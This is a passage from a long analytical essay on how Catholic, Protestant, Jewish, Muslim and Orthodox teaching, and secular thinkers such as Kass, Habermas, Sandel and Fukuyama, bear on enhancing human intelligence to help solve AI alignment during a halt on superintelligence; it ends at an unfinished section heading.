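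The Congregation judges germline editing slightly differently. It calls germline therapy illicit "in its current state", partly because the risks to descendants are considerable and scientists cannot yet fully control them, and partly because editing an embryo requires in vitro fertilisation. The first reason is provisional, and neither would apply if doctors learned to correct a hereditary disease safely inside the father's body. It would then be hard to find grounds in this passage for forbidding the treatment, though the same reasoning would not extend to using the procedure to raise intelligence.

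### Enhancement itself in Catholic teaching

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith discusses non-medical genetic engineering separately from therapy. Several of its objections concern consequences. It argues that engineering people for favoured traits would stigmatise those who lacked them and privilege whatever a particular culture happened to admire. It also argues that any judgement about which changes were improvements would be arbitrary. In the long run, it expects such engineering to harm peaceful coexistence and the common good.

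Its other reasons concern the act itself, which it calls an "unjust domination of man over man". It also sees in the attempt to create a new type of human being a wish to take the place of the Creator. A supporter of the enhancement plan could partly answer the first group of reasons. The plan needs only a limited number of researchers and doesn't require ranking a whole population by IQ, and the ability to solve alignment is a less arbitrary criterion than height or eye colour. The second group is harder to answer, at least for embryos, because someone else would have decided what kind of mind the child would have.

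It is unclear how much of this applies to adults. The opening question is about any genetic engineering that is not medical treatment, which would include gene therapy to make a healthy mathematician more intelligent. But the Congregation then discusses proposals to improve the "gene pool", which her treatment would not change. The Congregation permits gene therapy on non-reproductive cells "for strictly therapeutic purposes", which seems to exclude her treatment. The passage does not cover memory drugs, because they involve no genetic engineering.

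The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) deals with adults more directly. The Commission's theologians advise the Vatican, and Leo XIV approved the publication of their text. They define enhancement much as secular bioethicists do, and their examples include implanted devices and drugs that improve cognitive ability. They do not condemn these examples, but they attack transhumanists' "unrestrained and uncritical adoption" of the idea. They also ask "up to what point" people may improve performance and overcome limitations while keeping the good of the human being as the goal, a question that implies some enhancement is acceptable.

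The theologians regard the desire to surpass oneself as part of human nature. They distinguish a good form, openness to what lies beyond human nature, from a bad form that replaces or suppresses the human. Their model of the good form is Dante, who coined the word *trasumanar* for passing beyond the human in his ascent to heaven. He ascends by the grace of God, not by "more or less elaborate human techniques". The Commission would therefore not see a cognitive implant as a route to human fulfilment. That alone does not make implants forbidden, just as it does not make spectacles forbidden.

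Their case against transhumanism has four main parts:

- Transhumanists begin from resentment of the human condition, and especially of the body.
- They offer an elitist ideal of perfection, under which ordinary people may come to seem superfluous.
- They risk dividing humanity into a superior group and a primitive one, without explaining who would decide which people belonged to which.
- They tend to treat religion as an obstacle to research.

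The first and last of these do not fit the enhancement-first condition very well. Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers because they are afraid of dying, and someone can want that while being content with her body. The middle two fit better, because the plan would hand the most important decision in history to a small group of people whose abilities nobody else could match. Any institution that selected the volunteers would have to answer the Commission's question about who decides.

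A further disagreement concerns what intelligence is. In January 2025 two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and a capacity for moral truth, and cannot be reduced to skill at particular tasks. Quoting Pope Francis, it measures a person's perfection by the depth of their charity, not by how much they know. On this view, a programme to raise IQ by 105 points would leave the most important part of intelligence unchanged. Benson-Tilsen, who treats IQ only as a proxy, would partly agree.

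The two dicasteries also claim that transhumanism rests on a "fundamentally negative perception" of the body. This is fair to people who hope to leave their bodies behind by uploading, but less so to someone who takes a drug to keep her memory at ninety because she enjoys her life. The dicasteries say in the same note that the Church supports genuine scientific progress, so their criticism of transhumanist philosophy does not show whether they would object to the drug.

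### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The most authoritative of the recent texts is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. It is mainly about artificial intelligence, but part of the third chapter covers transhumanism and posthumanism, which Leo XIV treats as narratives underlying the development of technology. He signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

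Leo's central criticism, in paragraphs 112 to 120, is that transhumanists treat human beings as projects to be optimised. A project has a specification, and any shortfall is a fault to correct. That attitude is sensible for a bridge, but applied to a child, it makes her parents' approval depend on how well she performs. If she scored below her predicted IQ, she would disappoint them in a way that an unselected child with the same score would not. Adults can take the same attitude towards themselves, so the criticism also applies to enhancement that doesn't involve embryos or heredity.

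Leo also defends the value of limits, which he links with the heart and with human greatness. Disease is a limit too, but the International Theological Commission had warned a few months earlier against resigning ourselves to every limitation, and had welcomed what medicine has done for public health. It argued that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that people build families, schools and hospitals because they need one another. It added that disability can be an occasion for wisdom and beauty, although God does not directly will it. A transhumanist can accept all this and still ask why the limits people have now are the right ones, rather than slightly wider ones. The Catholic answer is that widening them, however far, would not give people what they are looking for. Leo therefore ends his discussion with an "authentic" way of being more than human, which comes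 through grace.

Paragraph 117 is the most relevant to enhancement. Leo states there that the issue is the underlying vision, not technology as such, so a brain implant is not wrong merely because of what it is. If two people had the same operation, one because they believed an unimproved human being is a defective product and the other to do some useful work, Leo's criticism would apply to the first and might not apply to the second.

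It is arguable whether Leo's condemnation would apply to the enhancement-first condition. Its advocates see enhancement as a means to survival, not as humanity's destiny, which counts in their favour. But a plan that starts from a target of seven standard deviations and works back to the number of edits required looks very much like a specification. A programme for adult volunteers that had no numerical target, and that researchers could stop whenever they liked, would be further from what Leo condemns.

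Paragraph 117 does not change the Church's position on embryo selection. The Congregation objects to the acts of destroying embryos and conceiving them in a laboratory, however admirable a couple's vision of humanity may be. A Catholic can therefore read Leo as leaving room for adult augmentation but not for the techniques that Benson-Tilsen considers most promising.

Leo wants AI development to slow down and the technology to be "disarmed". *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, from the National Catholic Bioethics Center, an American institute that advises Catholics on medical ethics, quotes his explanation of that word. To disarm technology is to stop it "dominating humanity", to free it from monopolies and to open it to public debate. He says expressly that this does not mean rejecting the technology. None of this is a call to ban superintelligence. A Catholic might well go further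 than Leo and argue that a machine able to outthink everyone would dominate humanity whoever owned it, and that a ban is therefore the natural way to do what he asks.

Other Vatican bodies take a similar position. The two dicasteries write that the danger of AI threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but consider misuse by malicious people more immediate and pressing. The Theological Commission describes general AI as a distant goal pursued with too little caution, and regards knowledge without a body, social ties or moral sense as a threat to humanity's true good. So the Church's official texts support concern about superintelligence and oppose transhumanism, but do not combine the two in a single policy. The papal adviser Paolo Benanti went further than these texts by signing the call for a prohibition.

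### Evangelical Protestants

Evangelical denominations' statements do not bind individual believers the way papal teaching binds Catholics. Most evangelicals share the Catholic view that life begins at conception, but many do not object to conception outside the body. They can therefore regard IVF as legitimate for a married couple who fertilise only the eggs they mean to use.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a similar position in its 2024 resolution *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies and the Dignity of the Human Embryo*. Its delegates condemned destroying embryos and sorting them by genetic fitness or parental preference. They asked members to use only reproductive technologies that respected the embryo's right to life, and to pay particular attention to the number of embryos created. They did not call for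 an end to all IVF. They also encouraged couples to consider adopting frozen embryos, a practice the Catholic Congregation did not approve.

Embryo selection for IQ is clearly incompatible with this resolution. Editing a single egg before fertilisation might not be, so evangelicals who oppose it need an objection to enhancement itself, which some have. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, whose signatories welcomed AI in medicine but rejected a worldview that saw it as a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". Like Leo, they criticised a vision rather than a device. The United Methodist Church, another Protestant body, was more specific about genes. Its 2016 Social Principles said that gene therapy without heritable effects should be limited to relieving suffering caused by disease,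 which rules out the healthy mathematician's treatment but does not mention her drug.

Two prominent evangelicals signed the call for a prohibition, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore, and both gave reasons that concerned only AI. Kim spoke of AI's potential to relieve suffering and objected to a rush to build machines beyond human control. Moore wanted powerful tools that would help cure diseases, but not superintelligence. Both men presumably oppose selecting embryos for intelligence, given what most evangelicals believe about embryos, but their remarks provide no evidence of how they would view a pill or an implant that enhanced it.

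### Jewish, Muslim and Orthodox Christian positions

Jewish authorities generally permit more than either group. Jewish law does not give an embryo outside the womb the status of a person, and a passage in the Talmud describes the embryo as mere water until the fortieth day. In 2001 the Orthodox Union and the Rabbinical Council of America, two leading Orthodox bodies, supported research on surplus IVF embryos on the grounds that an isolated fertilised egg lacks the full protections of personhood. Many rabbis also allow couples to test embryos for serious disease. These rabbis do not consider discarding embryos or conceiving them in a laboratory a decisive objection, so the argument over selecting for intelligence has to be about the selection itself. Rabbis who accept screening for a fatal illness are often much more reluctant to accept it for desirable traits.

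Muslim jurists commonly allow IVF when the egg and sperm come from a married couple, and many believe the soul arrives 120 days after conception. In 1990 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an international council of jurists, advised clinics to fertilise only as many eggs as they needed, but allowed them to let any surplus embryos die naturally. In 1998 the Muslim World League's council of jurists permitted genetic engineering to prevent and treat disease, but prohibited interfering with human genes to improve the race. These positions are nearly the reverse of the Southern Baptists' resolution, since the jurists are more permissive about the treatment of embryos than about the purpose of genetic engineering.

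Eastern Orthodox Christians have no single authority either. The Russian Orthodox Church's *The Basis of the Social Concept* (2000) accepts artificial insemination with the husband's sperm but condemns forms of IVF that create and destroy spare embryos. It also says that genetic intervention must not aim to perfect the human race artificially, and it allows gene therapy only for medical reasons. This is one of the clearer religious statements against augmenting adults, but it too covers only genetic methods.

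Every tradition considered here thus leaves at least some adult augmentation open, if only because its leaders wrote their rules with embryos and genes in mind. This does not amount to permission, since a church that has never ruled on cognitive implants might forbid them once someone developed one that worked, for the same reasons it gave for forbidding genetic enhancement. The techniques that remain open are also the ones Benson-Tilsen expects to be weak.

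### Whether averting extinction could justify enhancement

Advocates of the enhancement plan believe that everyone's life may depend on solving alignment. Whether a religious objector should make an exception when so much is at stake depends on whether she thinks enhancement is wrong in itself or wrong because of its probable effects.

Catholic teaching holds that destroying embryos is wrong in itself. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith applies the rule that "the end does not justify the means" even when doctors end the lives of some embryos in a multiple pregnancy so that the others may survive. It calls sacrificing a human life for therapeutic ends gravely immoral, and its reasoning does not depend on how many patients would benefit. It also keeps to the rule when doing so leaves a problem unsolved. After considering the proposals for the thousands of embryos already in freezers,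 it concludes that their situation is an injustice "which in fact cannot be resolved".

The doctrine of double effect does not give Catholics a way to justify embryo selection through IVF. The doctrine sometimes permits a good or neutral act despite a foreseen but unintended harm, as when a doctor gives a dying patient painkillers that could shorten his life. A clinic might claim that it intended only to transfer the best embryo and merely foresaw the loss of the rest. But the doctrine applies only if the act itself is permissible, and the Congregation considers IVF "intrinsically illicit". The claim therefore fails whether or not the survival of humanity would outweigh the loss of embryos.

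Producing children to save the world may also conflict with a principle that the International Theological Commission reaffirms: no human being may become a "mere means or instrument to either the species or society". Parents who wanted a child anyway, and would love her even if she became a gardener, would not be treating her as a mere means. It would be harder to say the same of a government programme that commissioned a generation of alignment researchers.

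The Catholic objection to enhancement itself is more flexible, because much of it concerns consequences such as stigma, inequality and damage to the common good. Extinction would damage the common good more, so if the risk of extinction were high and a few enhanced adults could reduce it, those parts of the argument might favour enhancement. Catholic teaching already allows some medical risks for the sake of others. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs, lets a living person donate an organ to a stranger if the dangers to the donor are proportionate to the good sought for the recipient. An alignment researcher who volunteered for an implant would be doing something similar, although a kidney donor does not acquire unusual power over other people, and the Catechism forbids disabling one person even to save others. Still, the teaching on organ donation shows that Catholics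 do not require every medical procedure to benefit the patient.

The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of authentically human life on earth. The Theological Commission quotes this principle against those who would redesign humanity. It is at least as good an argument against building a machine that might kill everyone. Someone who accepted both applications would have to decide whether a few people far cleverer than von Neumann were a greater threat to authentic human life than the problem they were supposed to solve.

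Jewish and Muslim law contain explicit rules for emergencies. In Jewish law, the duty to save life overrides nearly every other commandment, with exceptions that include the ban on murder. Discarding an embryo in a dish is not murder, because the embryo does not count as a person for this purpose, so a grave enough danger could in principle justify a great deal. But the danger must be real and fairly immediate. The eighteenth-century rabbi Yechezkel Landau allowed an autopsy to save a patient who was already ill, but not to gain knowledge that might help a future one. An enhancement programme that might help to solve alignment in fifty years looks more like the second case, although a rabbi who thought that AI already threatened everyone could argue that it resembles the first. Muslim jurists have a similar maxim, that necessity makes forbidden things permissible. They too require the necessity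 to be genuine, and the exception can go no further than the necessity requires.

This requirement is awkward for the enhancement plan, because the halt is itself a way to avert extinction. While it holds, humanity can survive without enhanced researchers, who would offer a safe way to obtain the benefits of superintelligence. MIRI considers the loss of those benefits a tragedy, but a religious objector need not regard it as an emergency. If the halt collapses within a few years, the researchers will arrive too late to help. The appeal to necessity is strongest if governments can enforce a halt for several decades but not indefinitely, so that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, whether or not anyone knows how to do it safely. Accepting that forecast gives an objector a good reason to change her mind if she regards enhancement as merely imprudent, but not if she believes that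 discarding an embryo is killing a person.

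## Secular objections: Leon Kass and the defence of human nature

People who do not believe in God and see an embryo in a dish as only a few cells can still object to enhancing human intelligence. The best-known secular arguments date from 1997 to 2004, after the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, persuaded many people that scientists would soon be designing children. These arguments were about clones, athletes and ambitious parents, so applying them to the enhancement-first condition requires inference. The main difference is that the children in this case would exist partly to solve a technical problem for everyone else.

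### Repugnance as evidence

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, wanted governments to ban human cloning. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, expanded a magazine article of the previous year, in which he had argued that people's horror at cloning was itself evidence against it. His reasoning can be put as follows:

Kass's first premise is that some acts, such as incest between a father and a consenting daughter, horrify almost everyone, though few people can fully explain why they are wrong.

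The second premise is that the horror in such cases is a response to a real wrong, and that the lack of a full explanation does not discredit it.

Premise 3: Human cloning provokes the same kind of horror.

Conclusion: The horror is evidence that cloning is wrong, and anyone who wants to permit it must show otherwise.

Kass claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes that "revulsion is not an argument" and admits that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

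That admission raises the main difficulty. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that people have long felt disgust at minorities they wished to exclude, including Jews and homosexuals. Anyone who relies on repugnance therefore needs a way to tell insight from prejudice, and cannot tell the two apart by the feeling alone. Econlib (2009) discussed Kass's essay from the standpoint of ethical intuitionism, which holds that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. An intuitionist can judge that incest is wrong without treating every feeling of disgust as a moral judgement, since watching surgery may disgust a person who is certain that the operation is right.

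Kass replies that changing attitudes may be a sign of moral decline, because he thinks films, jokes and new fertility treatments have weakened the public's disgust. He could be right, but this makes his view hard to test, since lasting disgust would count as evidence for it and fading disgust would not count against it.

Embryo selection for IQ, which parents can already buy, makes many people uneasy but probably horrifies far fewer than cloning did. Almost nobody shudders at a drug that improves concentration. A government nursery that bred children to work on AI would surely horrify more people than either. Repugnance is therefore evidence mainly against the most organised versions of the enhancement plan. To object to the others, Kass has to rely on the reasons he believes lie behind the feeling.

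### Children made to a specification

Kass's main argument rests on a distinction between begetting and making. A child conceived in the usual way comes from what her parents are, while a designed child comes from what they intend. Kass believes that makers stand above the things they make, however excellent, so a designed child starts life in the wrong relation to her parents. He calls this despotism, even when the parents are kind. Most parents have hopes for their children, he writes, but the parents of a clone will have expectations, because they chose genes that had already succeeded in somebody else.

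A child whose parents chose her from ten embryos for her genetic score is still a new and largely unpredictable person, not a copy of anyone, and her expected advantage is a few IQ points. Kass nonetheless treats genetic testing of embryos as an early step from begetting to making. He also complains that the principle of giving children "good chances in life" has no boundaries, and lists genius-level intelligence among the things it would justify. His objection has more force against a genome with several hundred deliberate edits.

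Kass treats health as the boundary. He does not object in principle to gene therapy that would heal an existing individual, and considers even germline therapy less radical than cloning. Mary Harrington drew a similar line in UnHerd (2025) when companies began to advertise broader genetic screening. She saw a compelling secular case for helping parents avoid passing on rare disorders, but warned that trying to engineer "super-babies" risked severe, lifelong harm to people who had not chosen it.

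A common reply to Kass is that a selected child cannot complain about her selection, because without it her parents would have had a different child instead of her. Kass dismisses this as a philosophers' trick. He argues that a man who passes on the AIDS virus in conceiving a child has plainly harmed her, even though she could not have been born otherwise. This is a good answer when the child is born with a disease, but high intelligence is not a disease. Kass still has to show that the relation between maker and made is bad for the child or wrong for some other reason.

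Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* contains the best-known reply. He distinguishes dignity as a moral status that every person has equally from dignity as excellence or nobility, which people have in different degrees. Technology might increase or reduce the second, but he sees no reason why a person's origins should deprive her of the first. Some parents might treat a designed child as a product, as some parents treat ordinary children, but that would not make her one. Bostrom also rejects Kass's reverence for what nature provides, because nature also provides cancer and dementia.

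Kass has a more practical objection that this reply does not address. The scientists who produced Dolly transferred 277 nuclei to obtain one live lamb, and nobody could ethically find out whether a similar technique worked in people, because the first trials would be experiments on children. This objection applies to iterated meiotic selection and extensive editing, but mostly not to ordinary embryo selection, since the couple could have conceived any of the embryos naturally. Animal experiments might show that the more radical techniques produce healthy bodies, but not whether a person far outside the normal range of intelligence would be sane, happy or honest, so the first generation of enhanced researchers would also be the first test subjects.

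Kass also objects to what he calls the meliorist view, which justifies a way of producing children solely by the excellence of the results. An enhancement programme aimed at alignment fits this view unusually well, because its advocates value it for what the children might later achieve. They could reply that saving everyone's life is a much better goal than producing a basketball star, but Kass regards separating procreation from sex and intimacy as dehumanising "no matter how good the product".

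### The author of her own life

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, Jürgen Habermas argues that to live as a free and equal member of society, a person must be able to see herself as the sole author of her own life. She must also be able to see other people as her equals by birth, which is difficult if one of them decided what she would be like. His argument does not rely on disgust or on the special value of natural conception.

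Habermas distinguishes genetic enhancement from upbringing by how the child can respond. A father who wants his daughter to become a violinist must persuade her, praise her and make her practise. When she is older, she can argue with him, work out how his ambitions affected her, and reject them. If he instead chooses genes for musical talent, he acts before there is anyone to answer him, and she cannot undo his choice by understanding it. Habermas accepts genetic treatment for serious disease because doctors can reasonably presume that the future person would agree to it. He does not think parents can presume this about talents. Even a good memory is not always a benefit, since some people would be happier if they could forget.

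Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, rejects a simpler argument from autonomy, that designed children are less free because their parents have pointed them towards particular careers. He replies that nobody chooses her own genes, so the talents of a child who wasn't designed would depend on chance. Habermas would answer that such a child may be disappointed by her talents, but they don't result from another person's plans for her life.

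Habermas's argument is harder to defend for intelligence than for musical talent. Bostrom argues that general abilities open more paths in life than they close. A highly intelligent woman can become a physicist, a novelist or a judge. If her parents enhanced only her intelligence and let her decide how to use it, she could reasonably feel that they had made her more the author of her own life.

That reply is weaker if she exists to solve alignment. Suppose a foundation paid for her parents' treatment, chose her genetic score, and hoped she would join its research programme at twenty-five. Its plans for her would be based on a problem that an earlier generation had failed to solve. If she preferred to play the cello, she would disappoint humanity as well as her parents. Her designers might say that she would have consented to help prevent extinction, since she too would want to live. But she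 could agree that somebody should solve alignment without agreeing that strangers may produce her for that purpose.

Still, there are no genes for alignment research, so a child's genes would give her only a general ability. She would learn the particular purpose from teachers, funders and family stories, influences that Habermas admits a person can learn to reject. The objection therefore depends partly on the institution. It is strongest against a programme that commissioned children and prepared them for a career, and weaker against a society that let parents select for intelligence for their own reasons and only hoped that some of the children would become interested in AI.

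### Life as a gift

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, asks what would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe, available to everyone and free of any dispute about embryos. He uses sperm sorting as an example because it lets parents choose a child's sex before conception. He concludes that the remaining problem is "hyperagency", the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes.

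Sandel begins by claiming that people's talents are not wholly their own doing. Spectators admire an athlete's effort, but they also admire natural grace, and nobody thinks that a mediocre player deserves a star's salary because he trained harder. Parents, similarly, do not choose their children's qualities, so they learn what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden". Sandel agrees that parents must improve their children as well as accept them, and he does not object to medicine. But he thinks that parents who design a child express a drive for mastery that damages their relationship with her, even if she remains free.

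In a passage that Macmillan reproduces, Sandel also argues that if people could make themselves, they would struggle to see their talents as gifts for which they were indebted, and that this would weaken humility, responsibility and solidarity. A successful person who knows she was lucky has a reason to share her wealth with people who were not, but if everyone's abilities were chosen, she might conclude that the poor should have chosen better.

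*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report the President's Council on Bioethics prepared while Kass was chairman and Sandel a member, points out that respect for nature's gifts is not enough to decide which ones to keep, since smallpox and malaria are also among them. The Council concludes that the "given" can serve as a guide only if something in human nature, such as natural procreation or the human life cycle, is good in itself.

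In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane makes a deeper criticism. He distinguishes two senses of "unbidden": what a particular person did not choose, and what nobody chose. If God exists, everything comes from somebody's will, so nothing is unbidden in the second sense. A believer may have good reason to accept God's plan, but an atheist has no such reason to accept the results of chance merely because they happened. Kahane adds that wanting to control something is different from recognising nothing beyond one's own will, because a person trying to do good must accept standards that she did not invent. He also argues that a government that forbids enhancement in order to preserve chance is itself controlling how people are born. This last point proves less than it seems to, because a person can choose to leave some things unchosen, as a host does when she lets guests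 bring whatever they like.

Sandel objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement, so his objection appears weaker against the enhancement plan than against ordinary designer babies. Parents who wanted a brilliant child because they feared human extinction would not be trying to perfect her for their own satisfaction. Preventing a catastrophe is also more like medicine, which Sandel accepts, than like selecting for height.

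However, while a halt holds, the plan is a way to obtain superintelligence rather than a way to survive. Superintelligence would give people far more power to remake nature than any gene therapy, so someone who shared Sandel's worries might see the plan as an act of mastery that prepares for a larger one. Sandel later warned that altering people to fit the world can distract them from changing their social and political arrangements. That reasoning supports the halt itself, which changes what companies may do and leaves children as they are. Kahane's complaint about controlling chance would not count against such a halt, because its supporters want to survive and have no particular attachment to the unbidden.

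### Human nature and equal rights

Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with democracy than with parents. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that human rights rest on human nature, meaning a set of characteristics, including reason, emotion and moral choice, that he called "Factor X". If biotechnology gave some people a different nature, societies might lose their basis for treating everyone as equals.

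Fukuyama still held this view more than twenty years later, when Walker interviewed him in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*. He expected elites to gradually separate themselves genetically, and thought it unlikely that anyone would deliberately breed a slave class like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. As a historical precedent for this separation, he cited medieval aristocrats, who were taller and mentally better developed than malnourished peasants. He said this visible difference helped convince people that the two classes needed different political rights.

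Superior ability would not necessarily create superior rights. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that equality requires only that people have a minimum capacity for moral personality. A person far above the minimum has no greater claim to justice than one just above it, just as a point near the centre of a circle is no more inside it than one near the edge. Bostrom adds that societies already contain people of very different abilities without enslaving the less able. Fukuyama's historical example nonetheless suggests that people may ignore a sound argument when a hierarchy suits them. His fear is better understood as a political prediction than as a claim about what enhanced people would be entitled to.

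The danger of a few thousand alignment researchers becoming a ruling class would come from their position rather than their intelligence alone, since they would know whether superintelligence was safe and the public would have no way to check. Fukuyama also told Walker that two Stanford graduates who marry are following their instincts, not trying to produce a race of tech entrepreneurs, whereas genetic engineering can serve "a clear social purpose". The enhancement plan has such a purpose.

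### Whether present intelligence is the right amount

Fukuyama also fears unforeseen consequences. Human emotions and abilities evolved together over hundreds of thousands of years, and he expects deliberate attempts to manage that process to go wrong. He predicted that people would probably want to increase intelligence first. The Council similarly argues that a change that improves one system of the body may harm another.

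Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a test for arguments of this kind in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Somebody who believes that increasing a quantity such as intelligence would have bad consequences overall should consider whether reducing it would also be bad. If she thinks it would, she is claiming that the present level is at least close to the best available. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she needs to explain it. If she cannot, she may be suffering from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are.

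She may have a good explanation. Bostrom and Ord consider four: evolution might already have produced the best level, the change itself might be disruptive, its results might be too risky, or it might not benefit the people who exist now. They answer the first by noting that evolution favoured reproduction in past environments, not well-being in present ones.

They also describe a harder version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical enters the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists cannot remove it, but they can give people a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, and the population becomes more intelligent than before. Few people would then want to add a new poison to the water to restore the old level. People who would keep the increase once they had it have less reason to refuse the same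 increase now.

The test works against someone who believes that a small increase in intelligence must be harmful. It is much less useful for deciding whether to raise IQ by 105 points, the target Benson-Tilsen favours, because a person can consistently think the best level is slightly above the present one but far below that target. The argument from risk also gets stronger as the change gets larger. The test does not apply to Habermas's or Sandel's objections, or to Kass's claim that making children is wrong in itself, because none of these depends on more intelligence having worse results.

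### Fukuyama on superintelligence

Fukuyama told Walker that general-purpose AI was "really, really big", but repeatedly declined to predict its political effects. He did expect it to develop faster than institutions could adapt. He also thought people would probably delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and that this would create a much sharper problem than existing uses of computers. Walker did not ask him about prohibiting superintelligence.

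Fukuyama doubted that a superintelligence could invent a better political order than liberal democracy. He thought political intelligence depends on knowing local circumstances, since policies that work in one part of India may fail in another. In his view, mathematically minded people often mistake their own kind of reasoning for intelligence in general. He added that some technology billionaires had gone from this assumption to believing that clever people ought to rule. Fukuyama (2025) returned to the theme that October in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, calling Silicon Valley a "virtual cathedral for the worship of geniuses" and arguing that AI cannot by itself build a new society. His more recent conversation with Mounk, *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, covers a more ordinary worry, whether AI will erode the practical skills that future generations need.

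These remarks are not an endorsement of the halt. Someone who doubts that intelligence brings much political ability might fear superintelligence less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The same doubt counts against their plan for enhanced humans, because a researcher with an IQ of 205 might solve the mathematics of alignment and still misjudge which government would seize the result.

Kass's writing on cloning resembles the case for a halt more closely. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, his testimony to Congress, Kass argued that a ban on cloning would give the public its first real control over technologies that threatened a "post-human" future. Someone who accepted this reasoning could easily extend it to machines that outperform all humans, although that is an inference from his views on biotechnology. They would then have a reason to support the halt and oppose the plan to end it through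 human enhancement.

### Objections from the left

Left-wing critics of enhancement usually argue first that it would worsen inequality. If only rich parents can afford the best embryo screening, their children will have a genetic advantage as well as private schools and inherited money. The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive organisation in California, has long opposed heritable genetic modification partly for this reason. The health lawyer George Annas and two colleagues went much further in 2002, warning that enhanced people might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary humans might attack them first.

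The Council took seriously the possibility of a biologically improved "aristocracy", but noted that new technologies often become cheaper and eventually benefit the poor. It added that unequal access is an odd complaint from people who think enhancement is harmful. Sandel similarly argues that governments could remove much of the unfairness with subsidies. These replies do not fully answer egalitarians, who may think enhancement is harmless to each child and bad only because of the hierarchy it creates. Subsidies would address this concern only if governments actually paid them.

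The enhancement plan is unusual because it can work without giving everyone access. Societies already train a small number of surgeons at great public expense, and patients benefit without becoming surgeons. An egalitarian could accept enhanced researchers for the same reason if the safe superintelligence they designed benefited everyone. She would have more reason to object if the researchers or their employers controlled it.

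Disability-rights critics are concerned with what selecting against disability expresses. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject an embryo or fetus because of a disability let a single trait stand for the whole person. She distinguished a woman who doesn't want any child from one who wants a child but not this particular one. Disability-rights critics also argue that many of the disadvantages of disability come from inaccessible buildings and hostile employers, which selection does not change.

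The usual reply is that choosing between embryos need not express any opinion of living people, just as a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida does not insult those who have it. Asch's distinction helps explain why the analogy is imperfect, since folic acid protects the child she will have, while selection replaces one possible child with another.

Ranking embryos by predicted IQ seems especially hard on people with intellectual disabilities, because it treats lower intelligence as a reason to choose someone else. Advocates of the plan could say that they need clever people for a particular task, as an orchestra needs good musicians, and do not think cleverness makes a life more valuable. But the analogy fits adult volunteers much better than embryos, because an orchestra auditions people who already exist.

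### Consenting adults and emergencies

Several of these objections are much weaker if researchers enhance themselves. Sandel, Fukuyama and the Council discuss adults directly, but the other answers below are inferences from what each objection assumes.

| Objection | Does it apply to a consenting adult? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repugnance | Sometimes | A memory drug disturbs few people, but merging two brains might disturb many |
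| Making instead of begetting | No | Nobody is designing a child |
| Authorship of one's own life | Mostly not | She chooses the change herself, unless her employer pressures her |
| Life as a gift | Yes | An adult can seek mastery over her own nature |
| Human nature and equal rights | Less strongly | The change dies with her, though she might still gain unusual power |
| Inequality | Yes | Rich adults could buy advantages too |
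| Disability rights | Less strongly | She does not reject another possible person because of a trait |

The Council adds an objection that is mainly about adults. A woman who overcomes fear by repeatedly facing what frightens her can understand how her actions changed her, but if a drug removes the fear, she experiences the effect without that understanding. The Council worries that achievements obtained this way no longer fully belong to the person. It asks whether someone whose brain implant had downloaded a physics textbook would really know any physics.

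It does not condemn every drug that improves performance, however. It accepts that a person who takes something to stay alert or sharpen her memory may be helping herself to learn, and that a surgeon who takes a drug to steady his hands is not cheating. An alignment researcher who could concentrate for longer would still have to understand her own proofs. An implant that supplied conclusions she could not explain would be more troubling. It would also make her less useful, because other people would have no more reason to trust her than to trust an AI.

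A threat to survival can justify enhancements that would otherwise be wrong. The President's Council on Bioethics suggests that armies might give amphetamines to fighter pilots even if students should not take them. It would allow people to override normal limits only with reluctance and only "when the whole itself is at stake". Human extinction clearly meets that condition, so a secular bioconservative could accept an enhanced alignment researcher on these grounds and still oppose enhancement in general. As with religious appeals to necessity, this justification is weaker while a halt is keeping everyone safe.

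The Council sets a limit even in emergencies. It would resist a drug that completely removed soldiers' fear and inhibition, because the drug might turn them into killing machines. Applied to alignment researchers, the same limit would also be a practical safeguard. A treatment that made a researcher more intelligent by removing her doubts or her sympathy for other people would destroy the reason for trusting her more than an AI. The Council's examples are all adults with jobs to do, and its discussion of emergencies does not extend the exception to creating children to meet them.

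## Disputes over transhumanism among opponents of superintelligence

Opponents of superintelligence have mostly avoided a public fight over human enhancement by leaving it out of the texts they sign together. The *Statement on Superintelligence* names scientific consensus and public support as conditions for lifting the ban, and neither condition mentions enhancement. Hardin quotes more than a dozen of the statement's supporters, and none mentions it either. Some describe AI in terms a bioconservative could apply to genetics. Mark Beall, for example, said superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris".

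### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

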